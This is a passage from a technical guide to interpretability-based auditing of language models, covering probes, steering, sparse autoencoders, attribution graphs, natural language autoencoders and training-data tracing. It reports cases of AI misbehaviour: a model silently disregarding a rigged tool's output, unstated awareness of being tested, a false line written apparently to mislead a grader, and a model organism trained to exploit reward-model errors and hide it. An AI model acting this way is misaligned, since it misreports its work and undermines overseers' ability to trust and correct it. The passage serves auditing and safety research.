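Suppose the domestic version scores 78 on average, the foreign version 74, and the patched run 77. Replacing that one state then removes (77 − 74)/(78 − 74), or 75%, of the penalty. Replacing everything at the first layer would only repeat the paired-input test, since it amounts to changing the input. Patching is more informative at later layers, where it can show at which tokens and how late in the calculation the country still matters. Each patch requires another run of the model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first, as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains.

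*Steering* uses a direction instead of a saved activation. The auditor averages the activations for foreign bids and for domestic bids, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the difference to length 1 to obtain a direction v. She can then add to an activation or remove its component along v:

a′ = a + αv  or  a′ = a − (v · a)v

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. Karvonen and Marks used one of this kind to neutralise the signals of race in their hiring experiment.

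The weights of a good probe are not necessarily a good direction for steering. In an online discussion of the DeepMind results, a commenter reported that probe directions classify well but do not work for steering or deletion. In that commenter's experiments, the difference between the two averages worked for both.

A strong push can also put the model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so its response may reveal little about its ordinary answers. The auditor should repeat the test with random directions of the same length and check that price and delivery time still affect the score. Ameisen and colleagues cite work in which similar measures based on deletion were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to remove a component.

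### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches test for factors the auditor already suspects, while a *sparse autoencoder* can suggest ones she has not thought of. Reading neurons directly rarely works, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

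A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that *feature* in the current activation. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation a and its reconstruction â, and λ sets the penalty for using more features. In a hypothetical example, the activation at the word "Gdańsk" might be 3.1 times a "Polish city" direction plus 1.4 times a "port" direction.

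A person or another model adds those labels after training, by looking for what the texts that most activate a feature have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the formula used in training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not anyone can understand the directions. The usual check on a label is whether it predicts where the feature will be active in new text. A label can pass this check by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to. For example, a feature labelled "foreign supplier" might instead respond to unfamiliar company names.

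Features can also be narrower than the concept the auditor cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They used a transcoder, a related tool whose features became less general as its dictionary grew. An auditor who suppresses one "foreign supplier" feature may therefore leave a dozen narrower ones active.

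*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The fully trained ones were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, but at identifying a concept from a single feature in only 21, and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20. Each variant had only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed real differences. Still, if a partly random autoencoder can perform almost as well as a trained one, a feature that seems meaningful is weak evidence of how the model computes.

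### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a single state, but an auditor who wants to follow an answer also needs to know how one state leads to the next. A *transcoder* is a similar network that learns to imitate what an MLP does, producing the MLP's output from its input by way of a few active features. In the *cross-layer transcoder* of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

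f_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) f₁ + D_(2→ℓ) f₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, f_ℓ lists the feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output. E and D are learned weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret.

An *attribution graph* maps which features fed which others on one prompt. To draw one, the researcher takes these steps:

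1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the full set of its attention weights.
2. Run the substitute with those patterns fixed, and add an *error node* wherever its output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate the contribution of every active feature to every later one.
4. Prune the parts that barely affect the answer.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

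The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the strength of the source and w is the total weight of the direct connections between them. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, the contributions simply add up to the target's input. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature of strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3 to a "say Austin" feature. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1 and an error node 0.2, the total input is 4.2.

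Pruning is essential because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have found Texas first and then the capital of Texas, or used a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

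The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, which fed "say Austin" features. The word "capital" fed a group of features that promoted the names of capitals in general, and this group also fed "say Austin". The shorter route connected "Dallas" directly to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model continued the text with words that were not capitals.

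For the main test, the researchers ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and identified the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Activating "California" would have been weaker evidence on its own, because a strong enough signal might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that had not used Texas to reach its original answer. The suppression results make that possibility less likely, because they show that the original answer depended on the features leading up to it.

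### Working backwards from a user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a misleading chain of thought. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and gotten 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 is exactly 4.

The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. In a comparison case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64.

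The researchers then changed the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion, while on the square root it kept reaching the correct result. This test needs only black-box access and is enough to show that the model relied on the suggestion in the cosine problem. Tracing also shows how the model used the suggestion, which its written steps had misrepresented.

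The graph could not show why the model attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues also chose an artificial problem and had a clear guess about what they would find, so the case does not show how well the method works when an auditor has no prior suspicion. In another run, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

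### Why the intervention carries the proof

An attribution graph describes the substitute model on one prompt. The error nodes make the substitute's output match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models produce the output in the same way. Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas graph as a hypothesis that became a finding only through the intervention. In that test, the original model answered "Sacramento", and it could have answered differently if the graph had been wrong. They caution that the features being changed still came from the substitute.

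The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. The researchers held the activations up to a chosen layer at fixed values, so effects on features before that layer had to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Their tests were still coarse, because they usually changed several features together and chose the layer that produced the largest effect.

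In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another with the effect of deleting the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. They also made the same change in both the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a claim about a long chain of steps needs a test of each step.

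An auditor who finds a "foreign supplier" group in a graph should write down how much she expects the score to rise when she suppresses it. She should then suppress the group in the original model, on bids she did not use to build the graph, and compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated features of similar strength.

### What the graphs leave out

The substitute is a poor copy when it runs without corrections. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding easy ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own experiment, so the figures are not comparable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes rebuilding individual activations from replacing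 the whole model, and argues for the stricter goal, under which a change to the substitute should have the same effect as a change to the original.

The error nodes stand for computation that nobody has explained. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to those words. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the error nodes from one kind of feature circuit severely disrupts the model, so the unexplained computation is important to the answer.

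The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain how those patterns formed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct. This is a serious weakness for the purchasing office, because an assistant that ranks bids has to choose among passages in a long input. The graph might show that an old complaint affected the score without showing why the model had selected it.

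Fixing the attention patterns can reverse the result of an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which Claude began to give dangerous instructions and then refused at the start of a new sentence. When they switched off the "new sentence" features, the model refused more directly if they kept the attention patterns fixed, but continued to comply if they let the patterns change. An auditor should therefore repeat important interventions with the attention patterns free to change.

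A graph normally shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that another feature has suppressed. If foreign bids lose points because something suppresses a "reliable supplier" feature, the graph of a foreign bid will not show that feature. Ameisen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by comparing pairs of prompts and including features that were active in either one. The office's paired bids would allow the same comparison.

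Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues caution against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits. They think it would very likely miss important computation, so an audit that finds nothing wrong should only slightly change an auditor's view.

### Labour and work on larger models

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone with a trained eye usually needed one to two hours to understand the overall picture for a prompt, and the interventions could take longer. In the invented paired-input test, 40 decisions changed when the supplier's country did. Tracing all 40 would take an analyst 40 to 80 hours before any interventions, and at the same success rate the analyst would be able to explain about ten of them.

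Interpreting a graph now takes longer than computing it, at least on smaller models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced circuits in the open-weight Qwen-3 models, and computing each graph took from seconds at 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two at 14 billion. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relied on human experts to derive the final circuits in a model with 4 billion parameters. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster the features automatically. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group them, but it tested this on only 15 reference graphs from one model, and the grouping ignores how the features influence one another.

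These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders rarely have the weights for commercial models, but developers can use the method on their own products. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2026 case in which a Claude model repeated its earlier answer instead of using the output of a rigged tool. A program that translates activations into English suggested that the model was reusing the old answer, and Anthropic confirmed this with attribution graphs. The bid-ranking assistant could fail in the same way if it kept using an old price after its currency converter returned a new one.

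Tracing may also have a narrower use for an office whose vendor has retrained someone else's model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that contain only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. In one case study, it traces why the reasoning version wrote "Wait" before reconsidering an answer, and the largest contributions came from features that the extra training had added. The same approach might reveal a country penalty that a vendor's training introduced, but it would not show one already present in the base model.

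### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In 2025, researchers began to disagree about whether sparse autoencoders were worth the effort. Smith and colleagues found that a probe using only a few autoencoder features coped worse with unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. They had expected it to cope better because it would ignore incidental cues. A probe with one feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

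Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results. Autoencoders had also seemed useful for finding misleading cues in data, such as the question marks in the DeepMind experiment, until the researchers found that simpler methods did about as well. A commenter on their post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, objected that they had used the same layer for every task, which could penalise autoencoders more than ordinary probes.

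Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for autoencoder features in detecting biological misuse when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that Kantamneni and colleagues found a smaller advantage for this kind of pooling once ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole prompt. The survey concludes that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies used different features, classifiers and baselines.

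Marks accepted the DeepMind measurements but disputed what they meant. He argued that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a probe that generalises better. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that the decision was also based on several other failed applications and on known defects of autoencoders. He thought such a large gap meant the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

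Another participant in the discussion raised a more important point for an audit of reliance, which is that a probe can be excellent at detecting harmful intent as the auditor defines it while the model acts on a slightly different concept. Similarly, a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour can predict their conduct better by understanding that idea than by measuring how well they match his own. The DeepMind contest measured detection, so its results don't show which tool better identifies what the model uses. Finding that out would require interventions on the features each tool finds.

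Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where nobody has data that isolate the unwanted reasoning. He and his colleagues had earlier removed gender cues from an occupation classifier by choosing which features to delete, without labelled examples of gender. A simple method of deleting gendered words later did well on the same task, which made him less confident in feature deletion for harder cases. The purchasing office can isolate the suspected penalty by writing bids that differ only in the supplier's country. An averaged direction and an intervention will therefore serve it better than an autoencoder, unless the scores vary for a reason that nobody there has thought to test.

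## Reading internal states as plain language

Attribution graphs are slow to interpret, and probes test only for factors the auditor already suspects. Some newer methods translate activations into ordinary words. These words usually come from another language model, which can make mistakes or invent things. Like tracing, these methods need white-box access.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

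A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and each round of training has five steps:

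1. Record an activation a from one layer of the original model.
2. Insert it into a fixed prompt for the first copy, the *verbalizer*, in the place where a word would normally go.
3. Let the verbalizer write a description of four or five short passages.
4. Give only the description to the second copy, the *reconstructor*, which produces a rebuilt activation â.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖a − â‖², and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

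A sparse autoencoder also minimises this error, but it passes the information through a learned dictionary instead of English text.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on summaries. To produce these, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 a passage and asked what a language model would have to be "thinking about" where the passage ended. During the later rounds, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. Nothing else in the training requires readable English. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

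The two parts could also use a private code hidden in readable sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text carried most of the information.

### What the reconstruction score measures

Researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

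FVE = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here ā is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned ā would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average error is 0.15 and the activations' average squared distance from ā is 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The Claude NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

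FVE is calculated by comparing lists of numbers, not by checking statements, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. It also covers only the layer that the NLA reads. A higher FVE does not guarantee a more informative description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for smaller models, yet it did best in four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information that the researchers knew to be there. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and when a text was written, although the reconstructions kept improving.

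Descriptions often contain false details. One description of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The error rate stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify individual statements. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by having another model reward accurate statements during a short final phase. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

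### The rigged tool

Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, auditors noticed that it sometimes disregarded what a tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users could not see tool outputs and told the model to report results accurately. The model gave its own answer, 491, and did not mention the discrepancy.

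The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and had returned to that answer instead of using the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the answer with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were active across the original problem, before the tool had run. Both the earlier answer and the tool's output influenced the final answer, but the earlier answer had more influence. The graph therefore supported the main point of the descriptions, but corrected the suggestion that the model had not used the tool's result.

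A paired-input test could have shown that the model did not follow the tool, but not that it had already computed 491.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph traced where the number came from, so it can't show whether they were right.

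### Foreign-language answers to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a user mentioned vodka. Plain-language descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

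The model seemed to be inferring each user's native language from faint and misleading cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the fine-tuning data. The NLA was useful here because researchers would have been unlikely to use a probe to check whether an English-speaking user was "really" Russian. However, only retraining the model without the faulty examples would prove that they caused the behaviour.

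### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention the test in its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unstated *evaluation awareness* by generating descriptions of the model's internal state at 50 random tokens in each response. If a second model found signs of awareness in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the second model on 97% of them.

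In 10 of 16 evaluations, the model counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives awareness rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

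These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 falsely indicated awareness and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens examined, from a response of several thousand, rarely included the relevant passage.

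The researchers could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect its beliefs. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model's activations towards or away from a state associated with being tested. In all six evaluations where they tried both, measured awareness rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were within the noise.

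### The auditing benchmark

The researchers also tested NLAs on a *model organism*, a model deliberately given a known flaw. This was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models preferred recipes with it.

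An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. It succeeded if it discovered the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training data did not include the documents about the invented study.

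The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. An NLA also gave no benefit when agents could search only the early training text, where they soon found the documents about the study. The choice of layer mattered too, as NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

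### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

Unlike an NLA, which gives an open-ended description of activations, an *activation oracle* answers a specific question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take both activations and a question in English as input, using about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the activations came from a conversation whose system prompt gave the assistant a certain personality, and the question was about the assistant's tone.

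The researchers tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. Some of these models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, and the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret tested. However, they often guess wrong and answer even when they have little evidence.

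The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model is treating a supplier as unreliable, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that seem plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. They therefore give more weight to statements an NLA produces unprompted.

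NLAs can also describe how two models differ, which would help an office whose vendor has retrained someone else's model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions trained to conceal a word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these versions.

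The *Jacobian lens*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), does not need a second language model. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would change the model's final-layer state at the same token and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the readout for an activation a is

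lens(a) = softmax(W × norm(J a))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting a final state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding states could cause malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This result is stronger evidence than the words alone because it shows that the states affected what the model did.

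The basic lens can list only single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Much of a model's processing also doesn't depend on the states the lens reads. According to Anthropic, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when researchers suppressed those states. A model might therefore mark a supplier down a few points for its country without any related word appearing in the readout.

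### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation and still give a false account of what it does. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part explains the state's role. If the verbalizer instead wrote there that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

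*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ordinary linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and treating them as hypotheses. They do not claim that a good reconstruction proves a description true, and they checked their case studies by other means, including editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse"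 or "house" instead.

In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's internal state and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd numbers more common, and it worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so steering did more than make a word from the edit more likely. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur in the public version of the model.

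Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but deny that this shows what the states are. The edited state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering would have the same effect in each case. They make the same point about evaluation awareness. A state that represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would also weaken when the prompt became more realistic. One of the researchers' own examples supports this, because they counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness.

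The most serious practical objection to reading internal states as plain language is that independent checks are hardest to find where auditors most need them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line saying it had not. The NLA descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can verify that the line was false, but the motive appears only in the descriptions.

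### Which claims survive

The objection defeats any claim based only on the reconstruction score. It weakens the case studies less, because most of their conclusions have other support.

| Claim | Independent evidence | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 reused its earlier answer, 491 | Attribution graph | The claim, except that the tool's output also had some influence |
| Faulty training data caused the foreign-language answers | The researchers found the data | The data existed and are a likely cause |
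| A state at the line break affects the rhyme | Steering changed the rhyme about half the time | The claim |
| Opus 4.6 distinguishes tests from real use | Comparison with real use, steering and edited prompts | Some internal state tracks the difference |
| Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested in 26% of SWE-bench problems | None for the figure or the belief | Only a comparison with rates measured in the same way |
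| Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader | The false line in its script | The line was false, but the motive remains a hypothesis |
| NLAs help to find a hidden objective | The researchers had planted the objective | The claim, for one model and about one run in seven |

The auditing benchmark is the best evidence that descriptions can correctly explain a model's behaviour as well as identify its states, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained the story of the Oxford study, and some of its description may have come from those weights rather than from the activation. This would hardly matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it would weaken the description as evidence about a particular answer.

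Tools that read activations as plain language do worst on claims about what a model relies on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether such tools help to predict how an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools did better than reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising their prompts and settings. The NLA outputs explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing used NLAs to help judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their attempts to improve the method raised the score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. An auditor can instead change the input and observe what the model does.

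### A rule for using readouts

An auditor should record a readout as a hypothesis and, before going further, write down which independent test would confirm it and which result would refute it. Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the part that identifies a state from the part that explains it, and reporting how often the tool's checkable statements are false. They treat that rate as the minimum error rate for statements nobody can check.

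Suppose an NLA describes the bid-ranking assistant's state as "foreign supplier, likely to deliver late, lower score expected". The auditor can check the bid to see whether the supplier is foreign, and she can use paired bids to test whether the country lowers the score. If it doesn't, she should drop the claim that it does, even if the phrase recurs often.

If the score does change, she can test whether this state contributes. She replaces "foreign" with "domestic" in the description, rebuilds an activation from each version, and adds the difference to the model's state. If the state contributes, the score should recover more than it does with random changes of the same size. A failed test would not rule out a contribution, because the reconstruction is imperfect and the relevant computation may happen at another layer.

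As with attribution graphs, finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An NLA produces hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The auditor must therefore choose where to look, and her report should state which tokens and which layer she read. If she cannot name a feasible test for a readout, she can use the readout to decide what to investigate next but should not report it as a finding.

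## Tracing behaviour to training data

If the bid-ranking assistant's penalty for a supplier's country is in the weights, the model learned it in training, and the repair depends on which data it learned from. A vendor can delete bad examples from the data it used for *fine-tuning* (later training that adapts a model to a task) and retrain the model. It can do much less about years of unflattering news that the original developer collected from the web. In earlier cases, training data contained the likely cause of Claude's foreign-language answers and helped a team find the hidden objective in the blind auditing game.

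Most customers never see this data, because developers usually keep it secret and a vendor that builds on another company's model has only the data it added. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, publishes all the text it trained its OLMo models on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct comprises 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Only about 0.03% of those tokens belong to the last stage, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. An auditor with limited time should start with that stage, because the set is small and its examples teach the model directly how to answer.

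Retraining without the suspected data is practical for a small fine-tuning set, but repeating the full training of a large model is far too expensive, so auditors need cheaper ways to estimate the result.

### Searching and classifying the training set

The simplest method is to look for text that would teach the unwanted behaviour:

1. Describe that text in advance, such as passages that link a country's manufacturers with late delivery, or examples in which an assistant marks down a foreign bid.
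2. Search the data for names and phrases that such passages would contain.
3. Have a classifier sort the results, and check a sample by hand.
4. Repeat the search for other countries and compare the rates.

In an invented example, 30% of the passages about one country's pump makers are negative, compared with 12% of those about its neighbours' pump makers. This would make the news coverage a plausible source of the penalty, but a model does not necessarily learn every association in its training text.

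Developers already use classifiers to remove dangerous material before training. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such filtering withstands later tampering better than training a model to refuse. But a classifier finds only content that someone knew to describe, and a keyword search misses the same content when it is worded differently.

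When a search of training data finds nothing, a control model can check the result. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic problems. They searched the web text for their test problems and found none. Control models trained without the arithmetic solved none of the 200 test problems. The control is stronger evidence than the search because it would also have exposed useful text that the search had missed.

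### Matching outputs to training text

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for the same words in the training data. Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. A search that halves such a list at each step needs only about 42 steps to find a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions. The system then works as follows:

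1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those that are long and contain unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system highlighted the phrase and displayed training documents containing it. For most web documents, the user can also open the original page to judge the source.

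Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and may not even support it. The phrase "poses a delivery risk" probably occurs in thousands of business reports that have nothing to do with a given supplier. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first.

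Output matching is therefore best at detecting copying. If the assistant's stock phrase about thin documentation appears word for word in the vendor's fine-tuning examples, and always in connection with a foreign bid, the auditor has good reason to retrain the model without those examples.

### Influence functions

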